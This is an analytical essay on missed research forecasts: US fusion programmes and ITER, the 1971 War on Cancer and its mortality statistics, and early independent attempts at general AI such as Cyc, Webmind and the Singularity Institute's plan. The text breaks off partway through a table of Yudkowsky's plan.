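Spending began slightly above the level set by Logic II, the plan for a plant in 2005, and fell below it in 1980. From 1978 to 1998 Congress appropriated about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, 29% of what Logic III required for those years. By 1979, programme officials had told GAO that they would miss the Logic III dates.

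The 1980 Act was meant to fix this. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes the Act as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, but Congress never appropriated the money it had authorised. The 1990 committee's plan needed a budget of $620 million in 1996, but the programme received $244 million. In the same period, Congress told the Department of Energy to stop working to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science.

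### How much of the delay money explains

Many fusion researchers say that fusion is late because governments would not pay for it. Stephen Dean, who chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, has made this case for decades. His *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* points out that the United States built no major new "stepping stone" after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton.

This part of the defence is sound. Under Logic III, the government would have followed TFTR with a machine to study a self-heating plasma in 1985, an engineering test reactor in 1988 and an experimental power reactor in 1991. Without any of these machines, there was no reason to expect a demonstration plant in 1998. The Department of Energy even finished a large magnetic machine of another type at Livermore, California, in 1986, then shut it down for lack of money before running any experiments.

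But some of the planners' dates hardly depended on which path Congress chose. GAO's table of the 1976 milestones lists 1981 as the year for proving scientific feasibility with a tokamak under Logics II, III, IV and V alike. TFTR was meant to do this, and Congress paid for it. Tight budgets delayed its construction, and it first ran in December 1982. Its operators did not put a deuterium-tritium mixture into it until December 1993. Its best pulse, in 1994, produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.27 against a goal of about 1.

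The Joint European Torus (JET) in England came closer. European governments built it to study plasmas in conditions close to those in a reactor, and many physicists hoped it would reach breakeven. It started in 1983 and set its record in 1997, producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.67. Dean says that TFTR, JET and a large Japanese tokamak all reached conditions approximating breakeven. That overstates TFTR's result, and the Japanese machine never used tritium, so its figure is a calculation of what it might have produced with it.

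One reason for the shortfall was physics that nobody knew in 1976. In the early 1980s experimenters found that strong heating makes a tokamak plasma lose its heat faster, so designers needed bigger machines or better ways of running them. More money might have led to this discovery sooner, but the plasma would still have lost heat faster than the planners had hoped.

Officials also missed dates for breakeven before the budget cuts. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it would prove the feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. No magnetic machine had reached Q = 1 with real fusion fuel by late 2026, so the work has taken at least 5.6 times as long as planned. Spending on fusion rose steeply for most of the 1970s, so a lack of funding is a weak explanation for missing the 1980 date.

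Another problem for the defence is that the planners' costs were also estimates. ERDA allowed $400 million in 1978 dollars for the tokamak that was to follow TFTR, and $1.2 billion to build the demonstration plant. The closest equivalent to that tokamak is ITER, an international machine now under construction in France. Dean notes that the official estimate for ITER had reached $11.4 billion by 1997. That is about $4.9 billion in 1978 dollars, or four times the planned cost of the whole demonstration plant. The estimates do not cover exactly the same items, and the ITER of 1997 was a larger machine than the one now being built, but these differences are too small to explain the gap. If Congress had funded Logic III in full, the programme would probably have run out of money well before 1998.

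The planners' own estimate of the total cost also shifted. In 1979 the Department of Energy told a House committee that a demonstration plant in 2000 would cost $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars, or about $9 billion in 1978 dollars. Three years earlier, the planners had estimated the remaining cost of Logic III after 1980 at about $14 billion. Nothing in those three years justified lowering the estimate by a third.

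Funding and scientific progress are also hard to separate because each affected the other. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, argues that outside events drove every large rise and fall in fusion funding and that scientific results were never enough alone. The oil crisis and the later fall in oil prices fit this argument well. But Rowberg finds that congressional support also weakened in the 1980s as legislators realised that commercial fusion was several decades away. In 1984 a House committee complained about Department of Energy statements that practical power was 40 to 50 years away. To that extent, the missed dates contributed to the funding cuts that researchers later blamed for the delays.

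Lack of funding therefore explains why the United States had no demonstration plant in 1998, but experience with the machines that governments did build suggests that a fully funded programme would also have been late. Any estimate of the delay is a guess. Full funding might well have produced a machine like ITER in the 1990s, and work on turning its results into a power plant would have started then.

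### ITER's successive schedules

ITER grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Its designers aim for 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. It will not generate electricity. The partners were due to decide on construction in 1998 but could not agree, and the United States left for several years. The partners then chose a smaller design, and in 2006 signed an agreement to build it.

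In 2006, ITER's members expected the first plasma in 2016. In 2010 they moved the date to 2019, and in 2016 they moved it to December 2025, with deuterium-tritium experiments in 2035. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research starts in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039. The overrun ratio for the 2006 estimate (actual time divided by planned time) is already 2, and it will be 2.8 if the machine starts in 2034.

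That comparison somewhat overstates the latest delay. The earlier plan called for a brief test in 2025 in an incomplete machine, after which engineers would have spent years installing the rest. The new plan drops this test and starts with a more complete machine. The date for deuterium-tritium operation, which matters more for fusion power, slipped by four years rather than nine.

The cost estimate has grown about as fast. In 2006 the partners expected construction to cost around €5 billion. By 2016 the estimate was about €20 billion, and in 2024 the organisation asked for roughly €5 billion more. The exact total is hard to calculate because members supply most of the parts themselves instead of paying cash, and each values its work differently.

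Problems with design and manufacturing, along with the pandemic, caused most of ITER's delay, though some members also paid late. The seven members committed to the first schedule before the design was finished, and they divide among themselves the manufacture of parts that must fit together to within millimetres. Engineers later found cracks in cooling pipes and misshapen edges on sections of the vacuum vessel, and had to take apart work they had already done. The members kept paying throughout, so ITER's record is evidence against the view that fusion needs only a committed sponsor, as Apollo had.

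### Ignition at Livermore

Inertial fusion allows another test of the underfunding defence, because its main sponsor in the United States was the nuclear weapons programme, which uses the same physics. Dean observes that inertial fusion did considerably better than magnetic fusion in funding and new machines. Its forecasts were no more reliable than those for magnetic fusion. In 1975 officials told Congress that inertial fusion would reach breakeven during fiscal year 1978, but by 1979 they were predicting 1984 to 1988.

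The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore was the laser that finally achieved ignition. In 2004 its builders were aiming for ignition around 2010. It began full operation in 2009, and a dedicated ignition campaign ended without success in 2012. On 5 December 2022 its scientists fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5. The overrun ratio is about 16 measured from the 1975 forecast, which allowed about three years, and about 3 measured from the 2004 target.

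The result proved that a laboratory could make fusion fuel release more energy than the laser delivered to it, but not that a power plant would work. The laser drew about 300 megajoules of electricity to produce 2 megajoules of light, so the target returned about 1% of the energy the facility took from the grid, and nobody turned any of it into electricity. NIF can fire only a few such shots a week, while a power plant would need several every second, each with a cheap and nearly perfect target. The Livermore team has since raised the yield to 8.6 megajoules, a gain of just over 4, but most of those engineering problems remain.

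NIF's director, Ed Moses, had been much more hopeful before ignition. Long Now's *A fusion breakthrough a lesson on the pace of progress* describes a 2010 talk in which he said that a laser fusion engine could produce "clean fusion power this decade".

### Private companies' dates

Since about 2015, investors have put billions of dollars into private fusion companies, many of which promise power much sooner than governments do. In a 2022 survey by their trade association, three-quarters of the companies expected fusion to generate electricity during the 2030s, according to Takeda and colleagues. The companies use these dates to attract investors as well as to forecast, and most of the dates are still in the future.

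Several of the nearer dates have already slipped. In 2014 Lockheed Martin said it could have a prototype of a truck-sized reactor in five years, but it later gave up the project. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, planned to show a net energy gain in its SPARC tokamak in 2025. By that year it had moved the date to 2027 and planned to have a first power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion Energy said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but Polaris was only starting up at the end of that year. Helion has also contracted to supply Microsoft from a fusion plant starting in 2028. This commitment is firmer than most in the history of fusion because it names a customer and a year close enough for the people who made it to see the result.

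## The War on Cancer after 1971

Cancer researchers received most of the money that Congress authorised for their plan, whereas American fusion researchers could say that Congress never paid for theirs. The War on Cancer is therefore a better test of what political backing and money can do for a hard research goal. The campaigners behind it hoped to have a cure by 1976. In 2026 cancer is still the second leading cause of death in the United States, although an American of any given age is much less likely to die of it than in 1971.

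### A cure as a national goal

Optimism about a cure predated the campaign. In the 1950s the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) began testing thousands of chemicals as possible drugs. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, the programme's first director, Kenneth Endicott, predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow".

In 1968 Solomon Garb, a physician, published *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*. He argued that researchers already had good leads and that the country should exploit them as it had exploited rocketry. He drew three lessons from the space programme: money can buy scientific talent, an agency works better if it reports directly to the president, and a clearly defined goal helps. In *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the campaign, Rettig (1977) calls this logic "simple if not simplistic". But it persuaded Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had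 lobbied for medical research for two decades. She gave copies of the book to her friends and helped to found a campaign group with Garb as co-chairman.

On 9 December 1969, five months after the first moon landing, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times, addressed to President Nixon and headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of drug treatment for childhood leukaemia, who believed that "we are so close to a cure for cancer" and that only will, money and planning were missing. The committee proposed conquering cancer by the country's 200th birthday in 1976, meaning that the disease would become as rare as smallpox or polio. It also reported that drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer.

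Congress took up the date in the summer of 1970, when both houses unanimously passed a resolution that called the conquest of cancer a national crusade "to be accomplished by 1976". Rettig found no one in Congress, the NCI or the scientific community who publicly objected that this was absurd. The resolution set a target rather than a forecast, and the advertisement was a funding pitch. Taken literally, the resolution allowed about six years, and 56 have passed, so the overrun ratio is at least 9.

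Ralph Yarborough, the senator who sponsored the campaign's first official study, recalled experts testifying years earlier that a billion dollars a year would reveal the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. This was a proper effort estimate, conditional on total spending of $10 billion. The NCI's budget reached a billion dollars in 1980, but by then inflation had halved the dollar's value. Its cumulative spending passed $10 billion in 1970 dollars around the mid-1990s. By that time researchers knew far more about the causes of cancer and could cure several kinds, but they had no general cure. The estimate's failure is partly excusable because the money came more slowly than the experts had specified.

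### What Congress enacted and what it paid

*The National Cancer Act of 1971*, which Nixon signed on 23 December, is far more cautious than the campaign. In it, Congress found that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when doctors have better ways to prevent and treat cancer. The act sets no date and does not contain the word "cure". Nixon's *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* is similarly guarded, saying that the law "can mean new hope and comfort" for millions of people.

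People still attribute the campaign's language to the law. *Mission Possible?*, a fiftieth-anniversary article from the New York cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering, gives the Act's stated aim as the "conquest" of cancer, a word that is also absent from the text. Benno Schmidt, the investor who chaired Yarborough's study, recalled in 1995 that he and his colleagues knew they needed basic research first, because nobody understood what cancer was.

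The campaigners also failed to get a separate cancer agency modelled on NASA. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the NCI's parent body, objected that cancer research depended on the rest of biology. Congress left the NCI inside the NIH but let the NCI's director send a budget straight to the president.

The Act authorised $1.5 billion for research over three years and $90 million for cancer control programmes run with the states. Congress appropriated about $1.4 billion, roughly nine-tenths of the total. The NCI's annual budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to $379 million in 1972 and $551 million in 1974, then barely kept up with inflation for the rest of the decade. The Scientist's *As War On Cancer Hits 25-Year Mark, Scientists See Progress, Challenges* puts spending over the first 25 years at about $28 billion. In 2025 the budget was $7.2 billion, around two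 and a half times the 1972 figure adjusted for inflation.

### A moon landing without Newton's laws

Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, said that an all-out effort to cure cancer would be like trying to reach the moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". When President Kennedy set the moon as a goal in 1961, engineers could already calculate the speed a spacecraft needed and the path it would follow. They still had to invent a great deal, but they could list most of the parts and estimate the work each would take. Cancer researchers in 1971 could not make such a list because they did not know what turns a normal cell into a cancerous one. The economist Richard Nelson later applied this contrast to social problems.

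Spiegelman worked on cancer himself and did not oppose funding for the field. In 1970 he had tested about 120 leukaemia patients for an enzyme found in tumour viruses, and he thought the results revealed something central about the cancer cell. The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter, later quoted him as warning that cancer funding was growing at the expense of basic biology and that cancer research could not flourish "in the midst of a biological desert". Schmidt answered that the NCI was paying for more basic research than before.

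Garb's side replied, reasonably, that doctors can sometimes cure a disease before anyone understands it. Newsweek's *The War on Cancer*, a progress report from February 1971, includes a first-hand account by William Gray, one of the magazine's correspondents. NCI doctors had treated his advanced Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph nodes, with a combination of four drugs that they had found largely by trial and error. About 35% of the patients in his group had died, but almost 40% had stayed free of disease for longer than any comparable patients on record.

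Trial and error is a poor basis for predicting a date, though. Success with Hodgkin's disease did not show which drugs would work against lung cancer, or when anyone would find them. Spiegelman's objection is therefore stronger against the campaigners' timetable than against their wish to spend more.

### The Special Virus Cancer Program

The timetable would have been much more plausible if, as one theory held, viruses caused most human cancers. A vaccine might then have prevented them, as vaccines had prevented polio, and researchers would have faced one problem with a familiar kind of solution instead of 200 diseases.

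The theory that viruses cause cancer had good support in animals. In the early 1950s Ludwik Gross gave mice leukaemia by injecting them with extracts that contained a virus but no cells. Researchers then found a mouse virus that could produce 23 types of tumour in hamsters. *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* describes the excitement that followed. Carl Baker, who wrote it and who directed the NCI when the Act passed, says that the virus programme's first aim was to find out whether viruses caused any human tumours and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them.

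The NCI set up a Special Virus Leukemia Program in 1964 and later broadened it into the Special Virus Cancer Program. Its managers borrowed planning methods from NASA and the defence industry and hired laboratories on contract. The historian Robin Scheffler, interviewed by the Cancer History Project, compares the program to building a rocket for a planet that people could not agree existed. The virologist Macfarlane Burnet thought there was no proof of human cancer viruses, and doctors knew from experience that patients did not pass cancer to their families. Proof was also hard to get, because the standard test of whether a germ causes a disease is to infect a healthy host with it, and nobody could infect healthy people with a suspected cancer virus.

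According to MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*, the NCI spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars on this work over 15 years, more than the later Human Genome Project cost. Nobody found a single virus behind human cancer, and the programme produced no vaccine. In 1974 a committee of outside scientists told the NCI to move most of the research from contracts to grants and to spread it among more people. By 1979 The Cancer Letter was reporting plans to phase out virology contracts.

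The most important result undermined the original theory. The Rous sarcoma virus causes tumours in chickens. By making mutant versions that did not, researchers traced the effect to a single gene, which they named *src*. A gene that can cause cancer is called an oncogene. In 1969 two NCI scientists, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, had proposed that all cells inherit oncogenes from ancient viruses and that radiation or chemicals can switch them on. In 1976 Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus found a close relative of *src* in healthy birds, but it was a normal cell gene that the virus had picked up from a chicken. Damage to a cell's own genes could therefore cause cancer without a virus. *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* recounts that Bishop and Varmus won the Nobel Prize for this work in 1989.

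*State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) argues that the programme contributed directly to this change of theory, partly by supplying the viruses, cell cultures and laboratories that the work required. Baker makes similar claims about its contribution to AIDS research, though he was defending his own record. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had less at stake. In 1982 he called it an "unfair public misconception" that the programme had failed.

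The programme failed at what its managers set out to do. Its defenders credit it with producing basic knowledge, which Spiegelman had said was missing, but that knowledge took a long time to reach patients. The drug imatinib, which blocks the protein made by one damaged oncogene, has turned a once deadly leukaemia into a condition that most patients can live with. American regulators approved it in 2001, 25 years after the *src* discovery and 30 years after the Act.

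The theory was also partly right. *Oncogenes and RNA splicing of human tumor viruses* attributes about 10.8% of human cancers worldwide to viruses. MIT News reports one in six, which probably includes cancers caused by bacteria. Vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus now prevent many liver and cervical cancers, but they protect only against cancers caused by those viruses.

### Measuring the results

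NCI officials kept setting targets after 1971, most of them for the death rate. The rates below are age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people a year, from the National Center for Health Statistics.

| Stated | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1971, Frank Rauscher of the NCI | Mortality down by a third by 1980 | Up about 5%, from 199 in 1970 to 208 |
| 1971, Rauscher | Mortality down by two-thirds by 2000 | Almost unchanged, at 200 |
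| Mid-1980s, NCI | Mortality down by up to half between 1980 and 2000 | Down 4% |
| 2003, NCI | No more suffering and death due to cancer by 2015 | About 596,000 deaths in 2015 |

The best-known independent assessment was *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), by John Bailar, a biostatistician who had worked at the NCI, and Elaine Smith. They found that between 1962 and 1982 annual cancer deaths in the United States rose by 56%, deaths per head by 25%, and the age-adjusted death rate by 8.7%. They considered the age-adjusted rate the best single measure and concluded that the country was losing the war. They recommended moving money from treatment to prevention. Critics replied that much of the rise came from lung cancer caused by decades of smoking, and that it hid progress against other cancers.

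Bailar and Heather Gornik followed up in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), reporting that the age-adjusted cancer death rate was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970, though it had fallen by 1% since 1991. They credited the fall mainly to less smoking and earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments "largely disappointing".

The death rate kept falling, and by 2023 it was 34% below its 1991 peak (American Cancer Society, 2026). *Cancer statistics, 2026* estimates that there would have been 4.8 million more cancer deaths if the rate had stayed at its 1991 level. It attributes the decline mainly to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The drop in smoking owes little to the search for a cure, since the Surgeon General had already warned Americans about smoking in 1964.

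Choosing 1991 as the starting point flatters the record, because the rate had risen for two decades after the Act. Compared with 1970, the fall is about 29%. Other measures give very different answers for the same half-century:

| Measure | Around 1971 | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 330,000 | 626,140 (projected for 2026) | Up 90% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 159 | 183 (projected for 2026) | Up 15% |
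| The same, adjusted for age | 199 | 142 (2023) | Down 29% |
| Patients alive five years after diagnosis | About half (mid-1970s) | 70% | Up 20 points |

The first two rows differ because the population grew, and the second and third because it aged. Suppose that each year cancer kills 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 and 1,000 of every 100,000 older people. If a tenth of the population is 65 or older, the overall rate is 145 per 100,000. Now suppose that both risks fall by a fifth, to 40 and 800, while the older share grows to 18%, roughly as it has in the United States. The overall rate rises to 177, even though the risk has fallen in both age groups. Age adjustment applies the new risks to a fixed population. With the original population, the rate is 116, a fall of a fifth. Statisticians now use the American population of 2000 as the standard (Doherty 2026, *Latest ACS Cancer Statistics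 Report Outlines Notable Gains, Remaining Gaps*). Bailar and Smith used the 1980 population, so their rates are not directly comparable with recent ones.

Five-year survival rates can rise without anyone living longer. A woman who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if a scan found the tumour when she was 64, but not if she noticed it at 67, even if the earlier diagnosis did nothing for her. Screening also finds tumours that would never have caused harm. If 50 of 100 patients survive, and doctors then find 50 harmless tumours in other people, survival rises from 50% to 67% while the same 50 people die. These two effects account for some of the rise in survival since the 1970s. Survival rates also don't measure the benefit of prevention, because they exclude people who never get cancer.

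Death rates avoid these errors, which is why Bailar preferred them. But they don't reflect some benefits, such as less disfiguring surgery or extra years for a patient who eventually dies of the disease. They also respond slowly, so an assessment in 1986 or 1997 was too early to show much of what the research of the 1970s had made possible.

### One word for about 200 diseases

Progress has varied widely between cancers. Acute leukaemia in children once killed within weeks or months, but about nine in ten American children with the most common form now survive. According to the society's figures, reported by FOX 13, five-year survival has risen from 32% to 62% for myeloma, a blood cancer, but only from 7% to 22% for liver cancer and from 15% to 28% for lung cancer. For pancreatic cancer it is still about 13%.

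This makes it unusually hard to predict when there will be "a cure for cancer". Suppose there are 200 cancers and each has a 95% chance of being curable by a certain year, independently of the others. On average, 190 would be curable by then, which would be one of medicine's greatest achievements, but the chance that all 200 would be is about 1 in 28,000. A single discovery that worked against every cancer would change this calculation, and the virus theory had seemed to offer one.

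Progress toward Rauscher's targets can be measured because a death rate can fall by degrees, while there is no comparable measure for the cure that the campaigners wanted by 1976. Rauscher's target was to cut mortality by one-third in nine years. By 2023, 52 years after he announced it, the age-adjusted rate had fallen by 29%, so the country has nearly reached the goal, with an overrun ratio of at least 5.8.

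## Independent builders who promised general AI around 2000

Fusion and cancer researchers asked governments for billions of dollars, but around 2000 several small groups outside universities and large firms said they could build general AI within a few years for a few million dollars or less. When the predicted dates passed, they usually blamed a lack of money. This explanation is hard to check because most of them did have very little. However, Cyc, an older project with a similar ambition, found sponsors and customers for four decades.

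### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium of American technology companies in Austin, Texas. Commercial AI programs of the time, called expert systems, applied rules taken from specialists and failed on anything the rules did not cover. Lenat thought they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that an object can't be in two places at once. He planned to have people enter this knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough of it to learn the rest by reading.

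Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) based their estimate in *CYC* on a one-volume desk encyclopedia with about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. They assumed a worker could encode at least a paragraph a day, which comes to about 150 person-years, and gave themselves roughly a decade.

The figure rested on a guess about how many new common-sense entries each article would need. In 1985 each article required dozens, but Lenat and colleagues expected this to fall to about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles. At that rate, the last 25,000 articles would need 2,500 new entries in total, compared with 600,000 at two dozen per article.

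Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, a blog post that quotes a magazine profile, reports that Lenat initially estimated twenty years, tens of millions of dollars and a 10 to 20% chance of succeeding. The 1985 paper explains, as few research plans do, what the team would do if it failed at almost every milestone.

A second estimate, from 1986, put the total at 250,000 rules. The IT History Society gives the labour in that estimate as 350 person-years, but other accounts give at least 1,000 person-years.

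Lenat became more confident as the work went on. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) reported half a million entries and expected 50 million by the end of 1994. He thought it would become cheaper at about that point to let Cyc learn mostly on its own, and jokingly gave the date as 1 September 1994. A year after that date, in *CYC*, Lenat (1995) counted about a million handwritten axioms and 100 person-years of work, and said the project was still "moving toward the transition point".

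Cyc had 15 million rules by 2016, according to WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). That was sixty times the 1986 estimate. The same year, Lenat spoke of the "doneness of Cyc" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) put the labour at 2,000 person-years, and people were still checking every axiom by hand.

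Cyc therefore took about 13 times the labour estimated in 1985, and between 2 and 6 times the labour estimated in 1986. The first ratio is slightly unfair because the 1985 estimate of 150 person-years covered only the encyclopedia. Getting Cyc to learn mostly by itself has taken at least 4.2 times as long as predicted, since it had not done so by late 2026.

Cyc did work as a reasoning program. Lenat and Marcus show how such a system can infer whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. It combines rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile", and it can list every step of the argument. Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and the Cleveland Clinic tried it in medical research. But its reception outside Lenat's company was "lukewarm", according to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata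 with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), possibly because outsiders could not examine it freely.

### From Webmind to OpenCog

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had taught computer science and psychology, had a different design. He saw the mind as a system of many small programs that recognise patterns in one another and create new programs. *Webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008) quotes his early promise to put a prototype on his website in mid-1997. He and five friends then founded a company, later called Webmind Inc., and got their first investment in early 1998.

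Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, recounts that the company grew to 130 people during the internet boom, about 45 of whom worked on the AI itself. The team twice believed it was nearly done. In 1999, when the parts began to work together, they thought "real intelligence was just around the corner", but the growing code became unmanageable and they rewrote its core from scratch. By the end of 2000 they had rewritten nearly all the code and thought they could start teaching the program. The version they completed in early 2001 had hundreds of interacting settings to tune and ran hundreds of times too slowly to be taught.

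After the boom ended, an overseas media company withdrew from a multimillion-dollar investment at the last minute, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel described its AI as three-quarters finished. The Webmind Inc. bankruptcy notice says that a program with human-level intelligence had been due in mid-2002.

About twenty of the AI staff continued as the Real AI Institute, a nonprofit that asked for donations to pay a team of about 15, most of them in Brazil. The institute wrote on its website that "only one thing can stop us", the need to eat. It didn't produce its digital baby, and Goertzel looked for other ways to pay for the work. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, a message from June 2001, he told potential backers that a biotechnology start-up would be much easier to fund than pure AI research.

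His next company, Novamente, earned money by writing software for customers and put what it could into general AI. In December 2004 an associated nonprofit, AGIRI, appealed for $80,000 to reach the next milestone, a program that could act and talk in a simulated world, by the end of 2005 (AGIRI's *Artificial General Intelligence Research*). In 2008 Goertzel moved the design into OpenCog, an open-source project.

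In 2010 he said that going quickly would take about ten AI programmers, plus enough engineers and support staff to bring the team to 33, at $5 million a year for five years. For that $25 million he expected a program with the abilities of a toddler, though he allowed that it might take from three to eight years. He said his answer had hardly changed in five years and probably wouldn't change much in the next five.

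| Year stated | Condition | Goal | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | Funding for the remaining team | A program that converses and learns from experience | 2002 or early 2003 |
| Mid-2001 | $500,000 and about 15 people | A "baby digital mind" | March 2002 |
| 2006 | "Proper funding" | Human-level AI | 2012 |
| 2010 | $25 million and 33 people | A toddler | About 2015 |
| About 2013 | $80 million and 80 people | General AI | About 2021 |

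The April 2001 estimate comes from Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, which adds that the program might be rewriting its own code a couple of years later. The 2006 estimate comes from Novamente's project plan, as summarised in *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!* (2006).

The calendar dates moved less than this table suggests. Goertzel called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and in 2009 he told an audience that he now had seven years left, according to The New Atlantis (2009). Forecasters should count down this way, and fusion forecasters mostly did not. But the estimated work grew from about 15 person-years for a digital baby in 2001 to 165 for a digital toddler in 2010, after nine more years of design and programming.

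### Other small teams

Peter Voss, who founded Adaptive A.I. in California in 2001, gave an explanation for why so few people were trying to build general AI. According to Goertzel, Voss said that 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence, that 80% of the rest thought building it was impossible or a long way off, that 80% of those who remained worked on narrow projects for career or commercial reasons, and that 80% of the others had the wrong theory. That leaves 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the field, or one researcher in 625, and Voss said that nearly all of these lacked the resources to carry out their ideas. The numbers are rough, and the last step is circular because nobody could know which theory was right until one worked. Voss's company later sold its technology for automating business phone calls.

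Hugo de Garis forecast in the title of a mid-1990s paper that he would evolve an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. He worked in Japan and then at Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt in 2001. Goertzel had already objected that de Garis was building hardware without a clear account of how it would produce intelligence.

The shortest estimate, three months, came from a Webmind programmer. He found Webmind's design too complicated and went home to Bulgaria in 2001 to build a thinking machine alone in his apartment.

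### Whether only money was missing

Goertzel's estimates all depend on the argument that his design was complete, so the remaining work was mostly programming, and he could hire programmers if he had the money. He recalled that by late 2000 the team had stopped having new ideas because it no longer needed them. He compared Webmind at the time its investors left to a rocket that lacked only its nosecone.

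Goertzel could not calculate in advance whether his design for a mind would work, as engineers can for a rocket. He had tried for years to turn his theory into rigorous mathematics and failed. In 2010 he conceded that the design still contained several research problems, each about the size of a doctoral thesis, and said the whole should work if all the parts worked roughly as expected. With so many parts, even a small risk of failure in each makes that condition hard to meet.

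His defence is that he always said what could be done with enough money, and nobody supplied it. Webmind had good funding only briefly, and Novamente never did. By 2010 his teams had programmed perhaps 40% of the design, and they had chosen those parts largely to suit paying customers. Investors also wanted an impressive demonstration first, and he needed their money to build one. This defence is fair, and the 2010 estimate has no overrun ratio because its funding condition was never met.

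Fusion's defenders make a similar argument about funding from Congress, but they can point to large machines that worked. The best evidence on whether money held back the small AI teams comes from Webmind, which had funding and wrote 750,000 lines of code in about three years. The team soon wanted to replace much of it, and one engineer then rewrote the most critical parts in about 5,000 lines. Two months after the company closed, the much smaller unpaid group reported that it had already rebuilt a third of the core. The slow part had been finding out what to write, and Goertzel concluded in 2001 that "there wasn't really any way to speed up the progress" of the thinking machine. He thought five years of secure funding would have helped the company survive, but that is a weaker claim than saying money was the only obstacle.

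Cyc is a better test because its funding lasted. It employed about 50 people for forty years, far more labour than Goertzel ever requested, and still did not become a general AI. Lenat could not have gone faster by hiring more people. The 1985 plan relied on a large group of lightly trained workers to enter the knowledge, but Lenat and Marcus report that total output generally fell when his company tried bigger teams. Cyc's design was very different from Goertzel's, so its failure doesn't prove that his would have failed too, but it does show that a small AI team with a detailed plan and steady money can still miss its goal by decades.

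Goertzel eventually raised more than he had asked for in 2010. In December 2017 SingularityNET, an organisation he leads, sold digital tokens for $36 million. Much of the money was meant for an online marketplace for AI services rather than the focused project he had described. His group later began rebuilding OpenCog from scratch.

The builders were right that they lacked money, but wrong about how much they needed and what to spend it on. Large language models, the general-purpose systems that did arrive, require huge amounts of text and computing power, which the builders' budgets hardly covered. The fastest supercomputer of 2001, IBM's ASCI White, performed about 7 trillion operations a second and would have needed some 1,300 years to train GPT-3. Goertzel's 2010 budget assigned $4.3 million a year to staff and left $0.7 million for computers and an office. Microsoft put $1 billion into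 OpenAI in 2019 alone, forty times Goertzel's whole five-year request.

Lenat had considered learning from text but rejected it. He wrote in 1995 that language understanding and machine learning "would probably never scale up" without a base of handwritten knowledge, because a program must already know a great deal to understand what it reads. Language models overcame this problem by learning the background knowledge and the language together, from far more text than any person could read. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus replied that such models were still untrustworthy and should be combined with a reasoner like Cyc. Models have since become much better at reasoning, mostly without the help of such a system.

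At Webmind, Goertzel's team first tried to have the program learn language by extracting patterns from texts, a version of the approach that later succeeded. It didn't work very well on the computers they had, so they turned to databases of rules that linguists had written by hand.

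## The Singularity Institute's first plan, 1999 to 2002

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, was twenty when he published his whole plan for building general AI, with steps, dates, staff and costs. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described how to bring about the Singularity, the name he and others gave to the creation of a mind smarter than any human. His method was a seed AI, a program meant to start below human ability and improve its own design until it surpassed humans. He also proposed a nonprofit to pay for the work, and in July 2000 he helped to found it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

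### Fourteen stages in ten years

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build, so he wanted to start an industry. A small group would write the core programs and give the code away. Volunteers and companies would improve the code because it would make ordinary software cheaper to write.

The first product would be Flare, a programming language designed to help programs read and annotate other programs. The second, Aicore One, would be a general reasoning program to which other people could add modules for particular subjects, such as chess or cash flow. Later versions would understand computer code well enough to translate and speed up any program, including themselves. The last product would be Elisson, the seed AI.

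Yudkowsky counted most of his time estimates from the day he handed Flare over to another programmer, after about a month of writing up the design.

| Step | Expected time |
|---|---|
| First public version of Flare | 6 to 12 months |
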